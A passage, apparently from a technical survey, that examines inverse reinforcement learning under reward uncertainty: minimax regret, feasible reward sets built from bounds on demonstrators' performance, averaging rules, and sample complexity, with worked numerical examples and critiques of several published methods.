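In their tests, exact computation was practical only for small problems. Dropping the requirement that these variables be 0 or 1 made the computation much faster, and the average error in the minimax regret was well under 10 per cent. But this approximation may miss the worst reward, so its answer is a lower bound on the minimax regret. An observer who needs a guarantee should do a final check with the exact subproblem.

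Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, report that computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard, a result they credit to Xu and Mannor. The problem becomes a linear program if the observer has a list of all nondominated policies, those strictly better than all others under at least one feasible reward. Only these policies can be the adversary's best rival. The loosened example has two such policies: always playing action 1 and always playing action 2.

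Oh and Kim give a faster way to make this list. The nondominated policies divide the feasible set into regions, each with its own optimal policy. Their algorithm starts from any feasible reward, finds the optimal policy, and uses Ng and Russell's optimality condition to write down the boundaries of that policy's region. It then steps across each boundary and repeats until it finds no new regions. The running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, though that number can be very large. They report that the method is orders of magnitude faster than an earlier one.

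### Preparing more than one policy

An observer may learn the true reward after preparing the policies but before using them. A rescue team, for example, must train in advance but can inspect the disaster area before it starts work. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study how to choose k policies for such cases. The observer has a finite list of possible models, which may differ in their rewards and transition probabilities. Once the observer learns which model is true, they use whichever prepared policy is best for it.

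In the loosened example, a single deterministic policy has a worst-case regret of at least 0.2. Preparing both action 1 and action 2 reduces it to zero, because under every feasible reward at least one of them is optimal. Similarly, in Lutz and colleagues' experiments, adding a second policy reduced regret more than any later addition, and on two of the benchmarks it removed regret entirely.

The problem is NP-hard even for one policy, but the proof uses models with different transition probabilities and allows only deterministic policies. A single minimax regret policy is easy to find if the transition probabilities are known, the list of possible rewards is finite, and the observer may randomise. The observer computes the best return under each reward and then solves one linear program. This is harder when the feasible set is described by bounds, because the list of its corners may be exponentially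 long.

### Asking questions to reduce regret

If the minimax regret is too high, the observer can ask for more information. Regan and Boutilier use questions of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the current range, so either answer halves the range. A person who finds such numbers hard to judge can compare a guaranteed outcome with a gamble instead.

The observer can next ask about the reward with the widest range. Regan and Boutilier propose weighting each range by how often the minimax regret policy or its worst rival visits the state-action pair, whichever visits it more. A reward that neither policy ever collects has no effect on the current regret, so the observer doesn't ask about it.

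In the loosened example, all three ranges are 0.6 wide, so their widths don't help choose a question. If the worst rival is action 2, the weighted rule leads to the question of whether r₂ is at least 0.3. If the answer is no, r₁ must be at least 0.7, action 1 is optimal, and the regret falls to zero. If the answer is yes, the minimax regret falls only from 0.167 to 0.156.

The weighted rule never leads to a question about r₃ here, because neither policy takes action 3. Yet if r₃ is at least 0.3, B's upper limit means that r₂ can be at most 0.3, and action 1 is again optimal. Regan and Boutilier's reasoning is sound when each reward has its own independent range, as they assume. But bounds on the returns of mixed policies link the rewards, so a question about an unused action can be just as helpful.

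The experiments used 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. With the weighted questions, the worst-case regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50, but proving this took longer. At the end, the ranges still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width, so an observer can find an optimal policy while most of the reward remains unknown. Asking about the widest range instead reduced the total width to 15.6 per cent but lowered the regret more slowly.

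A second test allocated computing resources to two servers, where answering a question requires demanding simulation. The problem had 900 state-action pairs, and the worst-case regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. On average, the questions covered 12 per cent of the pairs, compared with 68 per cent for questions chosen using the maximin policy. The worst-case regret was calculated with the faster approximation, so it is not a strict guarantee, but the regret under the true reward also fell almost to zero. In both tests, a simulated user gave accurate answers. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

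### Objections to worst-case rules

**Implausible rewards.** In the loosened example, action 2 is better than action 1 for only 1/72 of the feasible rewards by volume. Because of these rewards, the minimax regret policy plays action 2 one time in six, which lowers its average return from 0.82 to 0.74. In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli argue that worst-case methods can be too conservative for this reason, although they proposed such a method earlier in 2025.

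A defender of the minimax regret rule can reply that 1/72 is a share of volume, not a probability. If the observer has good reason to think (0.4, 0.6, 0) is implausible, they can state that reason as a further bound. The subproblem returns the exact reward that determines the answer, so the observer knows which reward to investigate.

Lazzati and Metelli also object that the bias from limiting rewards to a cube rather than some other bounded set is unclear. If the rewards in the loosened example can lie between −0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 1, the return intervals for A and B stay the same. But the minimax regret policy plays action 1 with probability 0.625 instead of 0.833, and its worst-case regret rises from 0.17 to 0.75.

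How serious this is depends on where the limits come from. If a scoring system awards between 0 and 1 points per action, the limits are part of the problem, and the answer should depend on them. But if the observer chose the limits only to keep the set bounded, the guarantee depends partly on that choice.

**Unbounded sets.** Without a limit on the rewards, the worst-case regret can be infinite for every policy, and the minimax regret rule then can't be used to choose between them. This happens in the loosened example because the two return intervals alone allow r₂ to be arbitrarily far above or below r₁, so every mixture of actions has infinite worst-case regret.

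The maximin return rule works better in this case. The observer still knows directly that policy A earns at least 0.5, and no other policy can guarantee as much. An observer who can't justify any limits on the reward may therefore have to use a policy whose return is known.

### Averaging over the feasible set

The average rule is easy to apply once the observer has the average reward, or centroid, of the feasible set. The best achievable return doesn't depend on which policy the observer chooses, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average return. An ordinary planner can do this by using the centroid as the reward. The centroid generally differs from the Chebyshev centre. Kim and colleagues also select a single reward from the feasible set, but by another rule.

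Regan and Boutilier say that minimax decisions are often easier to compute than decisions that maximise expected value under a prior, a probability distribution over rewards chosen before seeing the data. That seems wrong when only the rewards are uncertain, because planning with a known average reward is an ordinary planning problem, whereas minimax regret is NP-hard. Finding the average may take work. An observer can estimate it by drawing many rewards at random from the feasible set.

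Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses the average rule. It starts with a prior over rewards and updates it using the demonstrations. If performance bounds are certain, updating on them removes the rewards that violate them. A common prior gives equal weight to every reward in a cube. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior can favour some policies over others, even though it looks neutral.

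A variant of the car example shows how this happens. Besides braking late, the driver now has two ways of braking early, both of which keep the car on the track. Each reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The return from always braking early in one way is a single reward, while the return from braking late is a weighted average of two. Averages are less often extreme, so braking late is optimal in about 31.8 per cent of the cube and each way of braking early in 34.1 per cent. An observer who thought all three habits equally likely before seeing the driver would need a different prior.

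Lazzati and Metelli therefore replace the cube with a set that limits the values of states and the losses from suboptimal actions, instead of the rewards. In this set, every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal volume of rewards. The centroid of the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour then has a simple formula. If the expert is optimal and deterministic, the centroid can be rescaled to give the expert's action a reward of 1 and all other actions 0 in every state the expert visits. If the expert plays every action with some probability, as in the maximum causal entropy model, the centroid's reward for each action is the logarithm of that action's probability.

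These formulas need little data. In the deterministic case, the observer only has to see what the expert does in each state the expert can reach. If there are 20 such states, and the expert visits each of them in at least 10 per cent of trajectories, 60 trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95 per cent probability. However, the formulas apply only to behaviour without performance bounds. With return intervals or limits on regret, the feasible set has a different shape, and the observer would have to estimate its centroid by sampling.

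If the model of the expert is correct, planning with the centroid gives an optimal policy in the expert's own environment. In a new environment, this policy tends to repeat the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested this in a grid where the expert moves right and then stops. They then reversed the direction of each movement action. The agent tries to return to the states the expert visited and take the same actions there. That is sensible if the expert valued the actions themselves, but not if they were only a way to reach a particular place. The simulations compare the policies' behaviour but do not measure regret under a true reward.

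The main objection to the average rule is that its answer depends on the chosen weights. In the two-action example, an expert who always picks A shows only that a ≥ b. Suppose a rule change then lowers A's reward by 0.3. If all pairs with a ≥ b get equal weight, a exceeds b by 1/3 on average, and the observer should play A. But if the observer assumes that a is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and b anywhere between 0 and a, the average difference is only 1/4, and the observer should play B. Neither assumption is obviously more neutral. The minimax regret rule, which needs neither, plays A with probability 0.7 and loses at most 0.21.

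Lazzati and Metelli reply that their prior is a mathematical tool and that they do not assume the expert's reward was drawn from it. This answers the objection that the prior is a false belief, but it makes the average harder to interpret. If the weights aren't probabilities, a low average regret doesn't mean the observer should expect low regret. Lazzati and Metelli also note that their prior may no longer treat policies equally in a new environment, which is where the observer most needs the inferred reward.

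Unbounded sets are a problem for the average rule too, because equal weights on them have no finite total, so Lazzati and Metelli have to choose limits. The average rule also doesn't limit the worst-case loss. If the feasible set is almost evenly divided between rewards that favour A and rewards that favour B, the rule commits to one action and may lose almost 1, while an even mixture of A and B loses at most about 0.5.

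Huang and colleagues make a similar case against inverse reward design, a Bayesian method that treats the reward a designer wrote down as evidence about the true reward and then plans cautiously. They argue that their method is more robust because it doesn't assume a distribution over rewards. They also suggest that inverse reward design may be too pessimistic, since it can assume a different worst reward at each step or for each trajectory, whereas their method applies a single reward to the whole problem.

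Some rules lie between the two approaches. Regan and Boutilier describe a percentile criterion by Delage and Mannor that can be less pessimistic than maximin return, but it needs prior information and gives no bound on the loss. An observer can also maximise the average return among policies whose worst-case regret stays below a chosen limit. In the loosened example, a limit of 0.18 leads to playing action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 otherwise. Compared with the minimax regret policy, this raises the average return from 0.74 to 0.77 and the largest possible regret by about 0.013.

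## How further policies shrink the feasible set

Besides asking about individual rewards, an observer can learn more by watching another policy whose performance is bounded. Each new bound either removes rewards from the feasible set or leaves the set unchanged.

If the new bound is a return interval, the observer can check in advance whether it will remove any rewards. The existing bounds imply a smallest and a largest return, m and M, for the new policy. The new interval removes some rewards exactly when it leaves out part of the range from m to M. In the original three-option example, policy C, which plays each action a third of the time, must have a return between 0.4 and 0.533. An interval from 0.35 to 0.55 contains this whole range, so it removes no rewards. An interval from 0.5 to 0.6 narrows the range of r₁ from [0.6, 1] to [0.9, 1], that of r₂ to [0.2, 0.5] and that of r₃ to [0.1,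 0.4]. The diameter, measured by the largest difference in any component, falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

Kim and colleagues prove that a new limit on a policy's regret shrinks the feasible set exactly when it is lower than the largest regret the policy could have under the existing bounds. That largest regret is hard to compute, so simpler conditions are useful. When one expert is optimal, Poiani and colleagues' rough condition is that the new policy must behave differently from the expert and still perform nearly as well.

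### When one expert is optimal

In the formula from the first section, a reward that makes the expert optimal is a potential-shaping term, built from a function V of the state, minus a loss ζ(s, a) for each action the expert never takes. Poiani and colleagues add one condition for each further driver. If the driver's regret is at most ξ from every starting state, then for every starting state

Σ N(s) π(a|s) ζ(s, a) ≤ ξ,

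where the sum runs over all states and actions, N(s) is the expected discounted number of times the driver visits state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the driver takes action a there. They measure regret without the factor 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.9 it can be as large as 10.

The left-hand side equals the driver's regret. Substituting the formula for the reward into the driver's expected total cancels the terms in V from one step to the next, except V at the starting state, which is what the expert earns from there. The driver therefore earns the expert's total minus the accumulated losses.

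The paper's two-state example adds a second state, with no decision to make, to the two-action case from the first section. The driver who picks B makes one mistake and loses a − b in reward, so a − b is at most ξ. If ξ is 0.5, the feasible share of the unit square falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent. If ξ is 1 or more, the share stays at 50 per cent, because two rewards between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1.

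How often the driver makes the mistake matters too. If the driver faced the same choice at every step and always picked B, the total loss would be 10(a − b) with γ = 0.9, and a ξ of 0.5 would limit a − b to 0.05. If the driver in the two-state example picked B only one time in ten, the same ξ would exclude nothing. For a single action, the condition implies

ζ(s, a) ≤ ξ / (N(s) π(a|s)),

and the observer can use whichever starting state gives the lowest cap. A driver's mistakes also share one allowance, so they cannot all be as costly as their separate caps permit.

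Poiani and colleagues measure the shrinkage by multiplying these caps together, which gives an upper bound on the volume of possible losses. Without further drivers, each cap is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. In the two-state example, adding the second driver with ξ = 0.5 lowers the bound by a factor of 20, from 10 to 0.5. That factor overstates the effect because the loss could never exceed 1 even without the second driver. The loss's range only halves, and the feasible area shrinks by a quarter.

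The published version of *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a numerical check on a forest-management problem with ten states and two actions. The further experts were the intermediate policies of policy iteration, an algorithm that improves a policy step by step. Many caps fell well below 10. This is a best case, because each expert's ξ was its true regret, the lowest valid limit, which an observer who doesn't know the reward could not calculate.

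### Limits derived from other knowledge

Poiani and colleagues also suggest ways to obtain ξ without knowing the reward. If a driver is optimal for the same reward in an environment with different transition probabilities, ξ can be 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest total difference between the two sets of probabilities. With γ = 0.9, this exceeds 10 once the total difference passes about 0.056, so it is useful only for very similar environments. If the driver is optimal for a different discount factor γ′, ξ can be 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)), which already reaches 10 at γ′ = 0.8. An observer who knows the driver is optimal in another setting can do better by using that fact directly, since it is a set of linear conditions on the reward.

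The paper's remaining suggestion is to derive ξ from how closely the driver imitates the expert. If the two policies' action probabilities differ by a total of at most ε in every state, the formula gives a regret of at most ε/(1 − γ). This bound appears to be wrong. In the toy car example, suppose braking is worth 1, whether early or late, and sitting in the gravel is worth 0. The expert, who always brakes early, earns 10. A driver who brakes late one time in ten earns about 5.3, a regret of 4.7. The formula allows a regret of only 2 because it doesn't account for how one mistake can reduce the reward at every later step.

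Correcting the formula wouldn't help here. A bound derived only from the similarity of two policies holds under every reward for which the expert is optimal, so it can't rule out any of those rewards. ξ can shrink the feasible set only if it contains information about the reward.

### Lower limits and exact regrets

Lower limits on regret usually make the feasible set non-convex, because the observer doesn't know which other policy does better. An optimal expert removes this difficulty because the best achievable return is then the expert's. Requiring a policy's regret to be at least ξ gives the same linear condition as an upper limit of ξ, with the inequality reversed.

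If the driver loses exactly ξ from every state, the condition becomes an equation. The loss from the next state on, discounted to the present, is γξ, so the driver must lose the remaining (1 − γ)ξ at the current step. If the driver is deterministic and never agrees with the expert, each mistake therefore loses exactly that amount. Poiani and colleagues show that the observer can recover all the losses if there are enough such drivers to cover every action that the expert avoids. Only potential shaping then remains unknown, so the observer can calculate every policy's regret in that environment.

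Such data would be very unusual. If the driver agrees with the expert in even one state, the loss there is zero, which contradicts the equation, so the feasible set is empty. A more natural version would allow a different exact regret in each state. The loss at each step would then be the current regret minus the discounted expected regret at the next state, and states where the driver and the expert agree would cause no problem.

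### When no expert is optimal

Kim and colleagues use only imperfect demonstrators, and they bound each demonstrator's average regret over the starting states rather than its regret from every state. Their rewards are non-negative and sum to one, and they multiply regret by 1 − γ, so no regret exceeds 1.

A new demonstrator shrinks the feasible set if its regret limit is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs the existing demonstrators visit between them and α is the share of discounted time the new one spends on other pairs. To see why, consider the reward that gives 1/n to each pair the existing demonstrators visit and nothing to the rest. Every existing demonstrator earns 1/n under this reward, and no policy can earn more. Their regrets are all zero, so the reward is feasible whatever their limits are. The new demonstrator earns only (1 − α)/n, so its regret is α/n, and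 a limit below that excludes this reward.

If there are 10 visited pairs and the new demonstrator spends 30% of its time elsewhere, the limit must be below 0.03. This is less strict than it looks, because the best possible return under the test reward is only 0.1. If each visited pair were worth 1, the limit would have to be below 0.3.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-option example with rewards that add up to one, suppose the observer knows only that A's regret is at most 0.1. Policy B spends half its time on action 3, which A never plays, so the condition holds only if B's regret limit is below 0.25. But the reward (0.6, 0.4, 0) is also feasible, and B's regret under it is 0.4, so any limit below 0.4 shrinks the set. A policy that always plays action 2 visits no new pairs and can never meet the condition. But its regret under the same reward is 0.2, so a limit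 below 0.2 also excludes that reward.

### Getting close to an unseen optimal policy

An observer may want to know whether the policy that is optimal under the true reward is also optimal under every feasible reward, even if nobody has demonstrated that policy. Let d* be the policy's occupancy measure. Kim and colleagues define the gap as the largest regret of d* under any feasible reward. A gap of zero means that d* is optimal under all of them.

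Their Theorem 3.6 is the prediction section's bound on a new policy's regret, applied to d*. For any mixture of demonstrators with weights wₖ, occupancy measures dₖ and regret limits εₖ, the gap is at most Σ wₖεₖ + ‖d* − Σ wₖdₖ‖₁.

The bound is small only if some mixture of demonstrators behaves almost like the optimal policy, and mixing imperfect demonstrators rarely achieves that. For example, the optimal policy might never brake late. The time a mixture spends braking late is the weighted average of the demonstrators' times, so their mistakes don't cancel, and the mixture can come close to the optimal policy only if at least one demonstrator already makes few mistakes.

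### Demonstrators with different strengths

Theorem 3.7 is meant for demonstrators who are all far from optimal but good at different things. It starts from the fact that, under any reward r,

regret of demonstrator k = regret of d* + (d* − dₖ)·r.

Suppose the regret of d* under r is more than δ. If demonstrator k's return is at least εₖ − δ lower than d*'s, then k's regret exceeds εₖ, so r is not feasible.

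Kim and colleagues turn this into a condition on the demonstrators that guarantees a gap of at most δ. For every reward r that gives d* a regret above δ, there must be a demonstrator k and another reward r′ under which d* is optimal. Under r′, k's regret must be between εₖ − δ and its upper bound εₖ, and k must trail d* by less than it does under r.

The condition is much harder to meet than the argument suggests. Since d* is optimal under r′, k cannot outperform it there, so k must perform strictly worse than d* under r. But some rewards, such as one that is positive only for an action d* never takes, make d* the worst policy, and then no policy can perform strictly worse. The theorem therefore cannot give a bound below the regret of d* under such a reward. In a problem with one state, that regret is 1, the largest possible.

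Coverage can still help, because a demonstrator can exceed its regret limit without performing worse than d*. Suppose a driver starts at one of two junctions with equal probability and makes a single turn. The optimal policy, d*, makes the correct turn at both. One demonstrator makes the correct turn only at the first junction and the other only at the second, and each has a regret limit of 0.05. A reward that assigns 0.5 to each wrong turn gives d* a regret of 0.5 and each demonstrator a regret of 0.25. The demonstrators' regret is over the limit, so the reward is infeasible. Using both demonstrators instead of one reduces the gap from 0.5 to 0.1.

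This figure follows from an identity that Kim and colleagues prove for another purpose. As in the case with an optimal expert, any policy's regret is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the time it spends on the pair times the loss from taking that action instead of the best one. No loss is negative, so if d* spends no more time on any pair than the weighted sum Σ cₖdₖ, its regret is at most Σ cₖεₖ. The weights cₖ must be non-negative but need not add up to one. In the junction example, both weights are 1, so the bound is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

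This bound requires at least one demonstrator to take each correct action, but that demonstrator can make mistakes elsewhere. The bound grows with the number of demonstrators needed to cover all the correct actions. If there are twenty junctions, a different driver knows the correct action at each one, and each driver's regret is limited to 0.1, then the bound is 2, which is more than the maximum possible regret.

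Adding demonstrators can never bring the gap to zero if all their limits are positive. A reward that gives d* a positive regret can be mixed with enough of a constant reward to bring every demonstrator within its limit, and d* still has a positive regret under the mixture. Kim and colleagues conclude that their theory provides conditions for exact recovery under sufficient coverage. Those conditions can hold only if at least one demonstrator has a limit of zero, so the observer must already have an optimal demonstrator.

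### What a small gap leaves open

A gap of zero would not mean that the observer had found the true reward, because a constant reward gives d* no regret and so never adds to the gap. If the observer has only upper limits on regret, the feasible set always contains the true reward, the constant reward and every mixture of the two. Its diameter is therefore at least the distance between the true reward and the constant one, however many demonstrators there are.

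Suppose there are two actions, A and B, the true reward is (1, 0), and a demonstrator who always picks A has a limit of zero. The gap is zero, but every reward from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) is still feasible. A feasible reward can therefore differ from the true reward by up to 0.5 in any component, compared with 1 before the demonstration.

Kim and colleagues prove that, as the gap goes to zero, every feasible reward comes close to some reward that makes d* optimal. They call this recovering the feasible reward set of the optimal demonstrator. Classical inverse reinforcement learning would have produced the same set from watching d*, so the observer is left with the same ambiguity about the reward.

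Whether the remaining ambiguity matters for planning depends on which reward the observer chooses. A reward in the interior of the set of remaining rewards makes d* optimal and every other policy worse, except for policies that tie with d* under every reward in the set. A constant reward lies on the boundary, and a planner given that reward could return any policy, so the observer needs a way to avoid such rewards.

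### Adding constraints or selecting a reward

One remedy is to add bounds on the performance gaps between demonstrators. Bounds that require a positive gap exclude constant rewards, but the observer needs a source for this extra information.

Kim and colleagues also propose penalizing state-action pairs that no demonstrator visits. For these pairs, they tighten the inequality in their linear program so that v(s) must exceed r(s, a) plus the discounted expected v at the next state by at least δ. They prove that any policy that spends a share x of its time on unvisited pairs then has regret of at least δx − ε, where ε is the smallest of the demonstrators' limits.

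The constant reward remains feasible if δ is too small. In the three-option example with policy A as the only demonstrator and a limit of 0.1, the reward (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) satisfies all the conditions for any δ up to 0.1, because v can be 0.1 higher than necessary without exceeding A's limit. With δ = 0.3, the constant reward is infeasible, and action 3 must be worth at least 0.2 less than A's return.

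But nobody has observed that action 3 is bad. Demonstrators may avoid an action because it is harmful, or because they don't know about it, like drivers who have never noticed a shortcut. If they don't know about it, the penalty may exclude the true reward. Using the penalty therefore means assuming that demonstrators avoided the missing actions because those actions are harmful, and the observer needs a reason to believe this.

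Since many rewards usually remain, Kim and colleagues also give a rule for selecting one. The observer picks a baseline policy that is much worse than the demonstrators, such as one that acts at random, and solves

maximise (d̄ − d_base)·r over all feasible rewards r,

where d̄ is the average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures. The objective is the average demonstrator's return minus the baseline's. It is zero for a constant reward, so the rule never selects one if some feasible reward favours the demonstrators.

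In the three-option example, let A be the only demonstrator, again with a limit of 0.1, and let C be the baseline. The objective is then (r₁ + r₂)/6 − r₃/3, and every reward from (0.6, 0.4, 0) to (0.4, 0.6, 0) maximizes it. The rule therefore gives action 3 a reward of zero but doesn't determine which of the other two actions is better.

Selecting a reward does not shrink the feasible set or limit the worst-case loss. Like the maximum-margin criterion of Ng and Russell, the rule picks the reward that best separates observed behaviour from other behaviour, so the selected reward depends on the baseline used for comparison. If the baseline does something valuable that the demonstrators neglect, the selected reward may assign that behaviour no value.

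### Why pooling the data can fail

Other methods for imperfect demonstrators fit a single reward to all the data. Multi-demonstrator maximum entropy methods assume that every demonstrator chooses better actions more often, with a parameter β for how reliably each one does so. They then find the reward that makes the observed actions most likely. Ranking methods find the reward that best explains the ranking of the demonstrations. In Proposition 3.9, Kim and colleagues show that d* can have a large regret under the reward that either method learns, even when, by Theorem 3.6, the gap is arbitrarily small.

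The example for maximum entropy needs only two actions. One demonstrator picks A, the better action, 99 per cent of the time and has a regret limit of 0.01. Several others always pick B and have a limit of 1, which excludes no rewards. The good demonstrator's limit ensures that B is better than A by at most about 0.01 under any feasible reward. But the maximum entropy method depends on how often the demonstrators choose each action. If β is 1 for everyone, three demonstrators who always pick B are enough for the method to learn a reward of 0 for A and 1 for B. Lower values of β for the bad demonstrators raise the number needed, but for any fixed positive values, enough bad demonstrators will make the method prefer B.

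*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) proposes inferring each demonstrator's expertise from the data. The counterexample doesn't cover such methods because it fixes β in advance. But estimating β wouldn't help here, at least in a simple model with one β per person. Two people who always pick B look perfectly reliable, so the most likely explanation of the data is that B is better and the person who picks A is unreliable. A regret limit can show that A is better even when most people consistently pick B, because the limit comes from outside the data.

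The ranking counterexample has three actions and a true reward of (1, 0, 0). One demonstrator always plays action 1, two almost always play action 2, and one always plays action 3. The ranking method receives three correct comparisons, each ranking one of the other demonstrators above the one who plays action 3. Two comparisons favour action 2, so the method assigns it the entire reward. The policy that is optimal for this inferred reward has a regret of 1 under the true reward.

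This comparison isn't quite fair, because the feasible-set method also receives a regret limit of zero for the demonstrator who plays action 1, which shows that action 1 is optimal. It follows that this demonstrator beats both of those who play action 2. If the ranking method were given these two additional comparisons, it would assign the entire reward to action 1. The proposition therefore proves that both methods can fail, but not that they fail on typical data.

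### Experiments on a grid and a language model

Kim and colleagues tested their selection rule on a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals. The agent starts in a random cell and can move in four directions or enter a portal, which takes it to another cell. In one series of tests, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, so the twentieth is optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knows only one portal. These demonstrators are all far from optimal, but together they know every portal.

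Each demonstrator provided 100 trajectories of 40 steps and had a regret limit of 0.1. Kim and colleagues compared their method with maximum entropy, using β = 1 for every demonstrator. They left out the ranking method because it performed worse than both and needs a strict ordering of the demonstrations. The table gives the regret of the true optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

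| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One more portal each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The results for one portal each are more striking, because the feasible-set method improves greatly without any good demonstrator while maximum entropy hardly improves. Kim and colleagues say that Theorem 3.7 predicts this, but the theorem cannot give a bound below about 0.6. The optimal policy has that much regret under a reward given only for standing still in the middle of the grid, by trying to enter a portal where there is none. The experiment also measures regret under one selected reward, while the gap is the largest regret under any feasible reward.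 It therefore supports the general idea that coverage helps, but does not confirm the theorem.

A constant reward would score zero on this measure and beat both methods. The selection rule avoids constant rewards, so the low scores are probably meaningful, but they don't show how well a policy trained on the learned reward would do under the true one. Planning loss measures this and would have been more useful. The feasible-set method also had a baseline policy for comparison, while maximum entropy did not, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the regret limits from that of the selection rule.

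The other experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic questions. Each answer was a chain of one to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide or take powers. Each of the five demonstrators could use one tool and wrote a placeholder wherever another was needed. The baseline wrote the placeholder every time. Kim and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 questions to score answers, using penalties instead of exact constraints.

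The win rate, which is how often the model scored the correct answer above an answer with one wrong tool, served as a proxy for regret. Measuring regret itself would have required training another policy, and the result would have depended on the scale of the scores. On 200 validation questions, averaged over ten runs, the win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five. It averaged 0.702 across the different numbers of demonstrators, compared with 0.323 for maximum entropy. Giving every answer the same score would result in a win rate of 0.5 if ties counted as half a win.

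Kim and colleagues attribute the low maximum entropy score to fitting the pooled data of imperfect demonstrators. But here too, only the feasible-set method used the baseline answers, which contrast each correct tool with the placeholder, and this contrast may account for much of the difference. In the test, the wrong tool was a real one rather than the placeholder, so the test did not simply repeat the training data. Even after training on demonstrations of all five tools, the model failed to prefer the correct answer about a quarter of the time.

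## When the bounds are estimated or wrong

So far, the observer has mostly known every policy exactly, and every bound has been true. In practice, an observer may have to estimate policies and transition probabilities from a limited number of recordings. More data reduces the sampling error in these estimates, but it doesn't correct a false bound. For example, if a faulty timer adds 0.1 to every score, recording more laps makes the observer more certain of a score that is 0.1 too high.

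### Bounds on an estimated policy

Suppose the observer in the three-option example doesn't know that policy A plays actions 1 and 2 equally often and has to estimate this from recorded choices. After 400 choices, the estimated probability of action 1 has about a 95 per cent chance of being within 0.05 of the true value. Since the two rewards differ by at most 1, an error of 0.05 in the probability changes the calculated return by at most 0.05. The observer can allow for this error by widening A's return interval from [0.6, 0.7] to [0.55, 0.75]. In general, if the errors in the entries of an occupancy measure add up to at most η, widening the interval by η/2 at each end keeps the true reward in the feasible set.

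Without this allowance, a small error can have a large effect when two policies are similar. Suppose the returns are known exactly: A's is 0.65, and that of a policy that plays action 1 with probability 0.52 and action 2 with probability 0.48 is 0.66. The extra 0.02 on action 1 adds 0.01 to the return, so r₁ exceeds r₂ by 0.5, and the two rewards are 0.9 and 0.4. If the observer estimates the second policy's probabilities as 0.51 and 0.49, the same calculation gives a difference of 1, which would require r₁ to be 1.15, so no reward between 0 and 1 fits. Rob-ReL's guarantee avoids such cases by assuming that some reward satisfies every bound with a margin.

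### How many samples the feasible set requires

The Hausdorff distance measures how far an estimated set is from the true one. It is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. In the two-action example, the expert alone leaves all rewards with a ≥ b, and the second driver's bound narrows these to rewards with a − b between 0 and 0.2. Every reward in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so its distance to the larger set is zero. The reward in the larger set farthest from the smaller set is (1, 0), and its nearest neighbour there is (0.6, 0.4). If distance is the largest difference in any component, the Hausdorff distance is 0.4.

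In 2023, Metelli and colleagues used this distance to calculate how much data an observer needs when the expert is optimal. The observer can choose any state, action and time step, and receives a sample of the next state and of the expert's action. To get within ε of the true set with probability at least 1 − δ, any algorithm needs, on the hardest problems with S states, A actions and H steps, a number of samples of at least the order of

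H³SA (S + log(1/δ)) / ε².

With 12 states, 3 actions, 5 steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the number of samples needed is about 6.8 million, ignoring constant factors. Sampling every state, action and step equally often needs a number of samples that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so no other strategy can use far fewer in the worst case.

In the proof that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the inferred set of rewards, the errors that matter are those in the transition probabilities and mistakes about whether the expert ever takes a given action. How often the expert takes it is irrelevant, because an optimal expert takes only optimal actions, so even a rare choice proves that the action is optimal.

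The frequency of each action does matter for the imperfect drivers that Poiani and colleagues add. This may partly explain why Poiani and colleagues find the problem statistically harder than the one with a single expert. Suppose a driver faces one choice, picks the worse action 5 per cent of the time and has a regret limit of 0.02. The worse action can then yield at most 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 less reward than the better one. If the observer estimates the frequency as 6 per cent, the maximum difference becomes 0.33, which would exclude a true difference of 0.4. Additional drivers therefore shrink the set of feasible rewards but make it harder to estimate. Uniform sampling is still minimax optimal if the additional drivers perform close enough to the optimal expert.

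Restricting the rewards can make estimation much less reliable. Metelli and colleagues consider rewards that depend only on the state. Suppose one action leads to the left lane slightly more often than to the right, while another leads to each lane equally often. An expert who takes the first action must value the left lane at least as much as the right. But if sampling error puts the first action's estimated probability of leading to the left lane slightly below one half, the observer concludes that the expert values the right lane at least as much as the left. The reward that gives 1 to the left lane and −1 to the right is feasible, yet the nearest reward in the estimated set gives both lanes 0. The Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated feasible sets is therefore at least 1, however small the sampling error. If rewards can also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for the expert's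 action offsets the error.

A required performance gap can fail in a similar way. If the estimated probability is one half, the two actions look identical, and no reward that depends only on the lane can make one better than the other. Requiring any positive gap then leaves the estimated set empty. Metelli and colleagues conclude that estimating the transition probabilities isn't an efficient way to recover such restricted sets, though another method might learn rewards that depend only on the state.

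### Working from a fixed dataset

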